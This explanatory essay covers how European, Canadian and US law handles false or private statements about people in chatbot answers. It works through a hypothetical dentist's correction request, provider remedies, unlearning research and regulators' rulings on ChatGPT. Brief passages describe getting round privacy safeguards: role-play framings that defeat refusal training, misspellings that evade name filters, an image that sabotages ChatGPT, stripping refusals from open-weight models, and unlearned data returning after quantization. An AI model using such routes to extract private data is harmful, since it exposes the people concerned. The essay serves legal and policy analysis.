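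The court treated the statement as false because the operator had not offered any evidence that it was true. It made no difference that an AI system had written it. The court did not accept that users discount Grok's posts for that reason, since Grok describes its statements as based on facts. The operator had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them on its own account. The court issued this interim order without a hearing, so it carries less weight than a full judgment.

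The Munich court gave much fuller reasons when it ruled on the AI Overviews about the publishing house and one of its imprints in May 2026, also in interim proceedings. Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information and had to act only after learning of an obvious violation, as German courts had held for ordinary search results. The court disagreed because Google's system had evaluated the pages and written a new answer. If Google were not responsible for that answer, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since no other website had made the false claims.

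Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. But the court held that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it through further research. It added that AI Overviews would lose much of their usefulness if readers had to check every link. LG München I therefore prohibited most of the disputed claims and ordered Google to bear 80% of the court costs. Google said it would appeal, Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW.

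The Munich judgment leaves open two questions that could be decided in providers' favor. The court did not have to decide how much a clear warning next to a claim would matter, because the summaries contained no hint that they might be unreliable. It also considered whether a provider's duty to check a statement might begin only when someone reports it, but left this open because the publishers had already complained to Google twice.

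The three kinds of claim compare as follows:

| | GDPR complaint about accuracy | German claim to stop a false statement | Defamation claim in Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bring it | The living person concerned | People and organisations | People and organisations |
| Is fault necessary? | The company must have missed a reasonable step | No | Yes: negligence, or actual malice for a public figure |
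| Effect of a general warning | Not enough, according to the taskforce | Apparently little, though not fully tested | Helped OpenAI win |
| What it can yield | Orders and fines from an authority | A court order, with fines for breaches | Damages |

The CJEU held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that an authority can fine a controller only if it breached the GDPR intentionally or negligently. An authority can issue an order without showing either. The fine goes to the state, so a complainant who wants compensation has to sue separately.

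If German law applied to her case, the German route would be Lind's quickest way to stop a particular sentence. An American claim would be easier for her than for Walters, because she is not a public figure, but she would still have to show that a reader believed she had been convicted and that this harmed her. The GDPR is most useful when no such reader is known. Holmen saw the story about the murders in his own chat. A US defamation claim generally requires that someone other than the plaintiff received the statement, but his complaint under Article 5(1)(d) does not.

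## Correcting, erasing and blocking answers

A company can correct a wrong birthday by editing its customer register, but a chatbot provider has no such record to edit for the false statement about Marta Lind's conviction. Lind still has rights against the provider, but what the provider can do for her depends on where the statement comes from.

### Four rights without a record

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles Lind to a copy of the personal data that the provider processes about her. Apart from the model's parameters, this data could be in the training text, other users' saved chats, or a list of blocked names. The provider can easily search the list. It can also search the chats, but Article 15(4) protects the rights of the people who wrote them.

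The training text has no index of people. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it searches this text only for details it can tie to the person asking, chiefly an email address or phone number. If the name is common, it confirms only whether the name occurs. OpenAI said it can also search for other specific and verifiable identifiers. The sailing club's pages give no email address or phone number for Lind, but they do give a full name and date of birth, which together ought to qualify.

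Rectification under Article 16 usually means replacing a wrong value, such as a wrong date of birth, with the right one. The false conviction has no right value, so correcting it means getting the system to stop stating it. Article 16 also allows a person to add a statement to incomplete data, which a provider could do by giving the model a note whenever someone asks about Lind. But then users who had never heard of the conviction might read that she denies one.

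Erasure under Article 17 requires a ground, such as unlawful processing. Lind probably has such a ground for the birth-date answer. A minister could not have voting records erased, because Article 17 makes an exception for freedom of expression and information.

Article 21 is often the easiest route because Lind does not have to prove that a statement is false or find out where it came from. If the provider relies on legitimate interest, she can object on grounds relating to her own situation. The provider must then stop processing her data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests.

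### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer

People with or without an account can ask OpenAI to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, they submit the information, links to the chats, precise reasons and proof of identity through a privacy portal. OpenAI then weighs factors such as the person's public role, how old and sensitive the information is, and how it affects them. It may refuse the request, and it does not independently investigate disputed facts.

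OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, says the company considers correction requests based on the applicable law and "the technical capabilities of our models". The right to rectification in Article 16 of the GDPR contains no such limit. Technical difficulty can affect which remedy is reasonable, but it cannot remove the right.

Google lets people object to the processing of their data or ask it to correct inaccurate data in Gemini's answers. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* offers a request form in the Help Centre and a "Report legal issue" option in the menu below each answer. The menu is convenient for someone who has the answer on screen, but in Lind's case that person is the patient who asked about her, not Lind herself.

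Anthropic asks for the prompt, a screenshot or description of the answer, and any web addresses the answer cites. It warns that it does not link training data to particular people, which limits its ability to find someone's data. Under its policy for non-users, Anthropic replies within a month in the EU, but can take up to two more months in complex cases. It promises a reasonable effort to correct false answers but says this may not always be possible.

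Few figures exist on how such requests turn out. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248 (98%) at least in part. Most presumably came from people deleting their own accounts or chats, which are ordinary database records, so the figure is very weak evidence of Lind's chances.

### Marta Lind's request, step by step

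Suppose a patient sends Lind a screenshot of the profile that falsely lists a conviction. Lind asks the provider to correct the profile, erase the claim and stop repeating it. The provider's procedure resembles OpenAI's.

**Proving identity.** Lind uploads her passport. It proves her name but not that she is the dentist in the profile, so she adds a link to the clinic's staff page. Under Article 12(6), a controller may ask for extra proof only if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. Checks are sensible when a request could remove true information, because otherwise a politician's opponents could have the politician's record blocked. They matter much less here, because removing an unsourced accusation against a private person harms nobody, whoever asks for it.

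**Reproducing the answer.** The provider wants a link to the chat, but the chat belongs to the patient and may include questions about the patient's own health. OpenAI also checks whether its model produces the disputed information. If the conviction appears in 3% of profiles and an employee generates 20 of them, the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A provider that closed the case after 20 such profiles would wrongly reject more than half of these complaints. A dated screenshot with the exact prompt should therefore be enough to start with.

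While the provider checks whether the claim is accurate, Lind can demand under Article 18 that it restrict the processing, for example by suppressing the claim. OpenAI told the Canadian authorities that it may try to fine-tune a model to correct a confirmed error, and that it blocks the information if this fails. Lind should also say what she wants to keep, because a block on her whole name would remove the false claim that she was convicted but also stop patients from using the chatbot to find her clinic.

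The provider normally has a month to reply. If it refuses, Article 12(4) requires it to give reasons and tell Lind that she can complain or go to court. If it agrees, a useful reply would state which remedy it applied, in which products, and how it tested the result. When a tester finds no errors in n independent answers, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To support a claim that fewer than one profile in 1,000 still mentions the conviction, the provider therefore needs about 3,000 profiles with no mention of it. It can generate and check these automatically.

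Users may have read a false claim before it is corrected or erased. Article 19 requires a controller to tell recipients about a correction or erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The provider may be able to find the relevant chats, but only by searching what its users have written.

If the provider refuses or the claim returns, Lind can complain free of charge to the Swedish data protection authority. That authority would involve the lead authority, which for OpenAI is the Irish one. If Lind hears nothing about the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months, she can go to court over the delay under Article 78. She can also sue the provider directly in Sweden under Article 79.

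### Training the model to refuse

Developers can fine-tune a model on requests for private details paired with refusals, and on ratings that favour refusals. Because the model learns to refuse a type of question, this can protect people who have never contacted the provider. But the information remains in the parameters, and a request that differs greatly from the training examples may still extract it.

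OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that, in an internal evaluation, GPT-3.5 blocked private or sensitive information 98% of the time and GPT-4 100% of the time. The company provided no evidence to support these figures.

A 2% failure rate is substantial for a popular service. If users made 100,000 requests for private information a day, 2,000 would succeed, or 730,000 a year. The 100% figure does not rule out failures either. If the evaluation of GPT-4 used 1,000 prompts, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 300 successful requests a day at the same volume. The request volume and the number of test prompts are hypothetical. Some of the addresses obtained would also be wrong or already widely known.

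The average also doesn't show who succeeds in getting an address. The block's failures probably cluster around certain tricks, such as presenting the request as part of a play, rather than occurring at random. Someone who knows a trick that works may therefore succeed almost every time, while an ordinary user never does, however often they ask.

The figures also cover only part of what counts as personal information. OpenAI had trained the models to withhold personal identifiers such as home addresses, but had no measure of how often they disclosed opinions or rumours about people. When the Canadian authorities put the same questions to both models, GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5, which could not search. A model can withhold every address in a test and still reveal more about people overall than another model. A false claim that someone was convicted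 of a crime might not count as a failure in such a test, since it leaks no private fact.

### Filters and blocked names

An input filter checks the user's question and an output filter checks the answer. The simplest kind compares the text with a list of names or numbers. A more complex kind uses a second model to detect, for example, statements that a private person has a criminal record.

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and the company soon lifted the block. Several other names still stopped the chatbot, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as guilty of bribery, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment.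 *Ars Technica* reported that the names caused no error in OpenAI's developer interface, so the block was evidently in the ChatGPT product, not the model.

A name block affects everyone with the same name. A British-based theatre historian was also called David Mayer, and an environmentalist from the Rothschild banking family is called David Mayer de Rothschild. If one of 30 people called Marta Lind requests a block, and users ask about each of them equally often, 29 out of every 30 blocked answers are about someone who never requested one. One of the others might be a photographer who needs clients to find her.

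The provider could block the name only when it appears with "dentist", "Gothenburg" or the clinic's name, to avoid affecting other people who share it. But if a user asks about Lind and then asks "Has she ever been in trouble?", the second answer may contain none of these words. The filter would have to check the whole conversation, which takes more computation and can cause new errors.

Blocking only the false detail would be better still. OpenAI told Max Schrems in 2024 that it could not do this, but it has since told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it can block single details about public figures and leave the rest available. Lind needs selective blocking at least as much as a public figure does, because a complete block would also hide the one answer about her that is plainly useful.

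Filters that look for exact names are easy to get around, for example with a misspelling, another alphabet or hyphens between the letters. They can also be used for sabotage. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an image containing "David Mayer" in barely legible print could interrupt a ChatGPT conversation. A website could have used the same trick to stop ChatGPT from summarising its pages.

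### Correcting an answer through web search

After a correction request, OpenAI can make its models more likely to search the web when someone asks about the person concerned. OpenAI told the Canadian authorities that this effectively addresses the risk of inaccurate answers.

Its test results partly support this. When the reasoning version of GPT-5 wrote biographies of notable people, its hallucination rate was 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. But notable people have many reliable pages about them, while Lind has only a staff page and some old sailing results. No website states that she has never committed fraud. A profile based on the staff page would probably omit the conviction, but only because the page gave the model other facts to use.

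Search could make the birth-date answer worse, because even if the model might fail to recall the date, the system could open the sailing club's results and copy it. Lind would then do better to ask the club to remove the dates from its pages, which would also hide them from search engines and other chatbots.

### Unlearning and editing parameters

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces certain information. One common method uses the text to forget and a sample of other text to keep. If L is the model's average prediction error on a text, the program adjusts the parameters to minimise

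λ · L(keep) − L(forget)

The minus sign makes the program increase the error on the text to forget, and the weight λ sets how strongly the program protects everything else. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know", or edit a small group of parameters that seem to produce a fact. The GPT-J experiment showed that such an edit may fail when someone rewords the prompt.

Unlearned information can return in several ways:

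- **Rounding.** Companies often store parameters with fewer digits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, examined methods designed to protect a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After the researchers rounded the parameters to four bits each, the figure was 83%. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding undid many of the changes.
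- **Retraining on related facts.** Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and then asked about others. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, even though the retraining had not included the answers.
- **Repeated questions.** Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, found that almost all the methods they tested looked successful when the model always picked its top-scoring token. When it chose tokens partly at random, as chatbots usually do, the information reappeared over repeated attempts.

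The last result is the most relevant to users of commercial chatbots, because rounding or retraining a model requires access to its parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do all three. But these experiments mostly used fairly small open models and material such as news articles, novels and invented authors, so they do not show how hard it would be to remove one dentist's date of birth from a large commercial model.

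Unlearning can also damage what a model should keep. In *MUSE* (2024), Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on models with seven billion parameters. Most of the methods reduced recall of the target texts, but they often made the models generally less capable. They also worked poorly when requests came one after another, as they do when people exercise their rights against a provider.

In a more promising experiment, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a fresh model to imitate one that had been through unlearning. The copy resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted text, and training it took 60–80% as much computation. The method might suit a provider that handles thousands of requests at once, but it takes far too much computation for a single request.

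Even perfect unlearning would not solve every problem in the test answers. No training text mentions a conviction of Marta Lind, so unlearning has nothing to remove. Making the correct birth date less likely does not by itself make the model decline to answer. It may give a wrong date instead, and the provider would then have replaced an unlawful disclosure with a false statement.

### Retraining without the data

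A provider can also remove someone's data from the training text and train a new model from scratch. If the provider finds every copy, the new model cannot reproduce the information from what it learned in training. Training a large model takes months and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so no provider will do this for one person. But providers train new models regularly, and OpenAI says it filters verified personal details out of future training runs after a successful deletion request.

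OpenAI has also built a tool that masks private people's identifying details in the training text before anyone complains. It told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that, after training on a small part of a public test, the tool found 98–99% of the personal information in that test and wrongly flagged text in 3–6% of cases. Suppose Lind's date of birth is on eight results pages and the tool misses 2% of such dates. If the misses were independent, it would mask all eight copies about 85% of the time. But the pages have the same layout, so the tool would probably find all the dates or none.

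The remedies would affect two of the answers about Lind as follows:

| Remedy | Birth-date answer | Conviction answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Usually stops it | Stops it if the training covers accusations | Also refuses some harmless questions |
| Name block | Stops most versions in that product | Stops most versions in that product | Silences namesakes and hides her workplace |
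| Block on one detail | Stops it if the filter recognises it | Stops it if the filter recognises it | Can miss other wordings |
| Web search | May make it more likely | Makes it less likely | Depends on what is online |
| Unlearning | Makes it rarer, but the date may return | No training text to forget | Can damage other knowledge |
| Retraining without her data | Prevents recall | No reliable effect | Slow and very expensive |

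### Comparison with removal from search results

Search engines have handled similar requests since *Google Spain* in 2014. According to Google's *Right to be forgotten overview*, a person lists the web addresses to remove and the name for which they should disappear. Employees review each request. If they approve it, the page no longer appears in searches for that name, but it stays online and can still appear in other searches. Google applies the removal only to its services for European countries.

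Removing a single search result is much more precise than blocking a name. If Google removes one article from the results for "Marta Lind", her clinic's page and all the pages about her namesakes remain. Google can do this because a web address identifies the same document each time. A chatbot's answers have no such address, and it can express the same accusation in countless ways.

Search engines also have a settled rule for disputed facts. In *TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20, 2022), two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to remove links to articles criticising the group's investment model, which they said contained false claims. Google replied that it could not tell whether the claims were false. The CJEU ruled that the person asking must show that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need to provide only the evidence they can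 reasonably be expected to find, and do not need a court judgment against the publisher. Google does not have to investigate, and may refuse if the evidence does not make the inaccuracy obvious.

OpenAI similarly asks people to support their claims with reliable evidence. This is fair when ChatGPT summarises a newspaper article, because removing the summary affects readers' access to someone else's reporting. It is unfair when the allegation is fabricated, because no publisher's freedom of expression counts against Lind and Article 5(2) requires the provider to demonstrate that its data are accurate. To disprove a fabricated conviction, Lind might have to order an extract from the Swedish police's criminal records and send it to the provider. Her denial should be enough if the provider cannot name a source.

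### Whether suppressing an answer counts as erasure

The GDPR does not define erasure. Article 4(2) lists erasure and destruction as separate operations, which suggests that a controller can erase data without destroying every trace of them. Austria's data protection authority accepted this in 2018, when it held that a company could comply by irreversibly removing the link between the data and the person.

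Suppressing the conviction answer comes very close to erasing it completely. The claim is not in the training text, and there is no sign that the parameters contain it. If the provider reliably prevents the claim from appearing again, the only remaining copies are in users' saved chats and screenshots.

The birth-date answer is harder, because the model can still produce the date even though a filter blocks it. A provider's best argument comes from the search engine cases. The CJEU treats removal from search results as an exercise of the right to erasure, although Google keeps the page in its index. But Google can still lawfully show that page in other searches. Once a provider blocks Lind's date of birth in every answer, keeping the date in the model serves no comparable purpose. The GDPR also has a separate term, restriction, for storing data while preventing their use, and regulates it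 in Article 18. If a block always counted as erasure, there would be little difference between the two rights.

Providers can also cite the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, which mentions suppression alongside removal and does not dismiss it. In paragraph 102, the EDPB suggests letting people have their data erased even when no ground in Article 17 applies, and letting them report memorised data so that developers can try unlearning techniques. Paragraph 107 mentions output filters, erasure from a model's output data, and techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data".

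However, both paragraphs concern extra safeguards that count in the balancing test for legitimate interest. Paragraph 107 describes the measures for individuals' rights as going "beyond what is required by law", although paragraph 98 says that some of the listed measures may be mandatory in a particular case. The Opinion therefore supports using filters but does not establish that a filter satisfies Article 17.

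The more convincing view is that a reliable block erases the answer and satisfies an objection to it, but does not erase the date from a model that contains it. An authority could still reasonably accept a tested block for now if the provider also removes the date from the training text for its next model. The provider would still have a duty to erase the date, because Article 17(1) has no exception for technical difficulty, but the authority would be enforcing that duty proportionately. If models contain no personal data, as the Hamburg authority originally argued, Lind could not demand more than the block.

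A block also requires the provider to keep Lind's name on a list, perhaps for longer than anything else it holds about her. The list needs strong protection because it identifies people who want to keep something private.

None of these methods works for an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it. They can run the model without the developer's filters and can train it further to remove its refusals.

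## How regulators have ruled on ChatGPT's answers

If OpenAI refused a request like Marta Lind's, an authority could decide whether the refusal was justified. Authorities in several countries began investigating ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022. The most detailed findings on its answers about people come from Canada. In Europe, Italy fined OpenAI, but a court annulled the fine, and Ireland's authority now handles the main cases.

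### The Canadian investigation

In April 2023 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal information without consent. A month later it closed that complaint and started a broader investigation with its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Each authority applied its own statute, which for the federal office was the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). They published their joint findings on 6 May 2026.

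The authorities examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not later models, image and video tools, or products that other companies build with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The authorities considered OpenAI's measures for newer models, but only to decide whether it had dealt with the problems they found.

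Most of the evidence came from OpenAI itself, through written submissions, internal evaluations and interviews with employees. Between November 2023 and May 2024, investigators also used ChatGPT in the federal office's laboratory as ordinary users would. They checked, for example, how often it warned about errors and whom it treated as a public figure. This evidence established what OpenAI had and had not measured, but the authorities did not calculate their own error rate.

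OpenAI objected that Canadian law could not apply before ChatGPT's release, because until then the company had no staff or office in Canada. The authorities replied that OpenAI had already collected Canadians' information to build the product and was still using those datasets. They also rejected its argument that users' private purposes exempted ChatGPT's answers from the law.

### Disclosure without consent

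Under Canadian privacy law, consent can be express or implied by the circumstances. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta authorities concluded that OpenAI needed express consent to disclose personal information in ChatGPT's answers if the information was sensitive or the person would not reasonably expect the disclosure. They considered that people who are not public figures would not reasonably expect any such disclosure. Even public figures might not expect some disclosures of information that is already online.

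In its defence, OpenAI said it had trained the models to withhold private information, and it cited success rates of 98% and 100% that it never substantiated. It also said that private individuals rarely appear in answers because they rarely appear in the training text, and that a search engine was more likely than ChatGPT to reveal something about them.

The authorities found ChatGPT's training to refuse too narrow, because it covered details such as addresses but left out much of what counts as personal information. The argument that private people's details rarely appear fits the recall tests described earlier, at least for models without web search, but that rarity does not help the few whose details do appear. The authorities pointed out that search engines led users to existing pages, whereas ChatGPT could also generate new and false information about someone.

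Taken literally, the finding covers even the answer about Lind's workplace, since she is not a public figure. Canadian statutes exempt some "publicly available" information, but regulations define the term, and information does not qualify just because anyone can open the page. The same answer is lawful under the GDPR because patients' interest in finding a dentist counts in its favour. The Canadian authorities did not discuss a case as harmless as hers, and they might well treat it more leniently.

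### OpenAI's masking tool

After reading the authorities' preliminary findings, OpenAI told them about its tool for masking private information in training text. According to OpenAI, the tool uses context to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters. It can also recognise kinds of private information that OpenAI did not train it to find. If a text contains an opinion about someone, the tool removes the details that link the opinion to that person. OpenAI uses it on web pages, licensed text and users' chats.

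The tool would presumably mask Lind's name on the sailing club's results pages, so a new model could not learn which date of birth belongs to her. But masking affects only training, not the web pages ChatGPT opens while answering or the posts a user pastes into a prompt, so the workplace and illness answers would stay the same. Masking might make the invented conviction less likely, because models seem to hallucinate more about names they half recognise, but nobody has shown this for OpenAI's tool.

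### Why the authorities disagreed about consent

The federal office found the disclosure complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but its new measures would be enough if it kept its promises. The office relied on the masking tool, the training to refuse, clearer public explanations and the retirement of the old models. It also argued that many more people now know how companies train AI models, so OpenAI could rely on implied consent for its training data, provided it significantly reduced the risk to privacy.

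The argument about public awareness is weak. People may know that companies train models on web pages and still not expect a chatbot to tell strangers their date of birth. They also learned about the practice partly because OpenAI and its competitors had already adopted it, so accepting the argument could let a company benefit from ignoring the consent rules for long enough. The argument about reduced risk is stronger, although the evidence for the masking tool came from OpenAI's internal evaluations.

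British Columbia's statute does not allow this flexibility. People implicitly consent only if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and they voluntarily give the organisation their information for that purpose. Otherwise, the organisation must notify them and give them a reasonable chance to decline. Alberta has similar rules. If Lind lived in Vancouver, OpenAI would not have her consent, because she gave her date of birth to a sailing club for a race and OpenAI did not notify her. Masking her name later would reduce the harm, but it would not count as consent.

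The two provincial authorities therefore found the complaint unresolved. They concluded that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent their statutes require for scraped data. On this view, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully train a large model on the open web in either province. Yet neither authority ordered OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT, and both declined to rule on whether its newer models comply.

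### Quebec and the journalism exemption

Quebec's authority also found the complaint unresolved, but for different reasons. OpenAI had invoked an exemption for journalistic, historical or genealogical material that serves to inform the public. The authority understood OpenAI to be claiming that ChatGPT's answers were themselves journalistic. Under a test from an earlier Canadian case, journalism must meet three conditions:

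- It aims to inform a community about issues the community values.
- It involves original production.
- It follows a discipline designed to describe facts and opinions accurately and fairly.

The authority thought ChatGPT's answers met none of them, because they respond to one person's question, are produced statistically without editorial judgement, and are too uncertain in their accuracy. The first reason is debatable, because thousands of people may ask how a minister voted on the same bill. The last is much stronger, since a model that can include a false criminal conviction in a profile has no disciplined process for checking facts. The authority did accept that the exemption might cover some of the training text, such as articles licensed from newspapers.

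OpenAI also argued that when someone publishes another person's information online, a company can reasonably assume that the person agreed. The authority rejected this too, and said that OpenAI should not collect the information if it is unsure. OpenAI had not sufficiently documented whether people had received the necessary information or given consent. It therefore breached Quebec's statute both by collecting their data and by disclosing it in answers.

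### Accuracy

When the authorities asked how accurate ChatGPT's statements about people were, OpenAI could not tell them, because it had never tested this for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In OpenAI's own evaluations in nine fields, such as history and mathematics, GPT-4 was about 70–80% accurate, and GPT-3.5's accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower. From these figures, the authorities concluded that between 20% and 50% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and subject.

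OpenAI rightly pointed out that these tests did not measure the accuracy of personal information. It referred instead to a study in which ChatGPT hallucinated only 3% of the time. But the models in that study were summarising a document they had been given, which is much easier than writing someone's biography without a source.

The federal statute requires personal information to be accurate enough for its purpose, so not every answer has to be correct. OpenAI described its purpose as generating relevant, plausible text. The authorities instead considered the uses OpenAI allowed, which included asking ChatGPT for biographies and getting help with decisions about job applicants, as long as a human reviewed those decisions. A few mistakes can do more harm in an assessment of a job applicant than in a wedding speech.

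The federal and Alberta authorities found that OpenAI had breached its duty of accuracy. British Columbia's authority found a breach only where someone used an answer to make a decision about the person it described, or where the answer went to another organisation. Quebec's authority made no finding because its statute applies only when an organisation uses the information to make a decision about someone, and the authority saw no evidence that ChatGPT had done so.

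Much of the authorities' reasoning concerns what users need to know. They criticised ChatGPT's warning about mistakes because it appeared in small grey type below the input box rather than beside the answer. They also criticised OpenAI for not telling users how accurate ChatGPT's statements about people were and for not consistently citing sources. Fixing these problems would make a patient less likely to believe that Lind is a fraudster, but it would not stop ChatGPT from generating the accusation.

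The authorities had recommended that OpenAI link to sources for personal information in answers and highlight any facts for which it had no source. Such highlighting would be particularly useful when ChatGPT invents a conviction, but OpenAI has not committed to it. OpenAI did promise a Canadian blog post linking to its article "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?". The federal office considered the complaint conditionally resolved based on this promise, web search and new accuracy tests.

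The new tests gave very different results. One of them, PersonQA, uses questions about individuals that are meant to provoke hallucinations. Without web search, OpenAI's models were between 15.5% and 70% accurate, with an average of 41%. That comparison did not include GPT-5, whose reasoning version had hallucination rates of 3.7% and 1.0% in the biography test described earlier.

Even these low rates can add up within an answer. If they apply to each factual claim and the errors are independent, a biography with 20 claims written without search has about a 53% chance (1 − 0.963²⁰) of containing at least one error. With search, the chance is about 18%.

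### Access, correction and OpenAI's promises

All four authorities found that OpenAI had not given people adequate ways to access, correct or delete their information. OpenAI acted on a request only when it could verify that the information belonged uniquely to the person asking, and it gave no figures on how often it could do this. Someone with a common name might therefore be unable to get their information corrected or blocked.

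The federal office nevertheless considered these complaints conditionally resolved. One of its arguments about access was that information OpenAI cannot tie to one individual may not be that individual's personal information. This is reasonable for a stray name in a forum post, but it would be a poor reason to reject a request about the conviction answer. That answer gives Lind's occupation and city, so a patient can recognise her even if OpenAI has trouble checking who sent the request.

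The results on the issues most relevant to answers were as follows:

| Issue | Federal office | British Columbia and Alberta | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in answers | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach, unresolved | Breach, unresolved |
| Accuracy | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach, in British Columbia only for some uses | No finding |
| Access, correction and deletion | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach, conditionally resolved |

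OpenAI disagreed with the findings but made several further commitments. In the one most relevant to answers about people, it promised to test a measure that makes its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' underage relatives, even if a current web page contains them. Unlike masking, this measure would also apply to information found through a search. The deadline for the test was 6 November 2026, and OpenAI must send the authorities quarterly reports until it has met all its commitments.

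### Italy's block and fine

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it processed, had no legal basis for using the data for training, and did not check users' ages, and that some of ChatGPT's statements about people were false.

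In April, the authority agreed to suspend the block if OpenAI met nine conditions. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024) lists them. Two were especially important for people who appear in answers. OpenAI had to let them object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT, and let them correct false statements or, where correction was technically impossible, have their data erased.

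By the end of April, OpenAI had published a notice about training, created an online form for objections and erasure, and asked users to confirm their age. It said it was still researching corrections, and that people could meanwhile send requests by email or through the form.

In January 2024 the authority formally accused OpenAI of breaching several provisions, including the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR. It considered that generating inaccurate or outdated personal data conflicts with that principle, but acknowledged that OpenAI had taken some measures against errors. OpenAI replied that it warned users and was improving its models, and that studies had found lower hallucination rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than for its main competitors' models. The comparison is a weak defence, because a model that hallucinates less than its competitors may still not be accurate enough.

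In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The infringements behind the fine, as Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists them, were:

- failing to notify the authority of the data breach in March 2023;
- not identifying a legal ground before training;
- not informing people properly;
- not checking users' ages;
- not carrying out an earlier information campaign as ordered.

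Inaccurate answers are not on the list, so the authority did not fine OpenAI for false statements about people, even though these had been one of the reasons for the block. The authority sent its files on continuing infringements to Ireland. These files presumably included the accusation about accuracy, since ChatGPT was still generating false statements about people.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

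OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled it on the first of them, that the Italian authority was no longer competent, and did not examine the others. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A company whose processing affects people in several EU countries normally deals with one lead authority, in the country of its main or only EU establishment.
2. According to an opinion that the EDPB issued in 2019, if a company acquires such an establishment during a case, the case moves to that country's authority unless another authority has already made a final decision.
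3. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's only EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after Italy had formally opened its case and almost nine months before Italy's decision.
4. Italy should therefore have transferred the case to Ireland.

The Italian authority had argued that only cases about continuing infringements moved to Ireland, and that it could still punish infringements completed by February 2024. It relied on a passage in which the EDPB says the problem arises "mainly" with continuing infringements. The court drew the opposite conclusion, because "mainly" implies other cases. It added that an authority should not have to decide what kind of infringement occurred before it is clear whether that authority is competent to handle the case. Other authorities investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

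The court's practical argument has some force, since disputes over whether each infringement was complete could delay every case. But Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, a data protection lawyer, found the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive in *Establish, Then Escape?*, published in June 2026. According to the news site PPC Land, they argue that the court decided Italy had lost competence without deciding that Ireland had gained competence over earlier conduct. Perhaps no authority can now punish that conduct.

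The data breach illustrates the problem, because OpenAI's 72-hour deadline for reporting it passed before the Irish subsidiary existed. The law firm ADVANT Nctm is more optimistic in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) and expects the Irish authority to take up the original accusations. The uncertainty could encourage companies from outside the EU to launch a product first and choose their authority later. Christakis and Monga would like the CJEU to settle the question.

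As of June 2026, the Italian authority had not appealed to Italy's Court of Cassation but still could, according to PPC Land. A successful appeal would not by itself produce a ruling on false answers, because the fine did not concern them.

### The complaints in Ireland

When the Irish authority leads a case, it investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national authorities concerned. They can object, and if the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB decides. So if Lind complained in Sweden about her invented conviction, the Swedish authority could influence the outcome. It could also ask to handle the complaint itself under Article 56(2), which covers cases that substantially affect people in only one country. A false claim about one Gothenburg dentist might qualify. The Irish authority could still decide to take the case, and would have good reason to, because OpenAI offers the same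 system throughout the EU.

The gap that Christakis and Monga describe should not affect the complaints about Max Schrems and Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because noyb filed both after February 2024. It is less clear whether it affects Łukasz Olejnik's complaint, since OpenAI refused his correction request in spring 2023. If the refusal is a continuing infringement, which is plausible as long as OpenAI has not corrected the error, Ireland's regulator should be competent to handle the complaint. If the infringement was complete when OpenAI sent its reply, Olejnik could face the same problem as the Italian authority.

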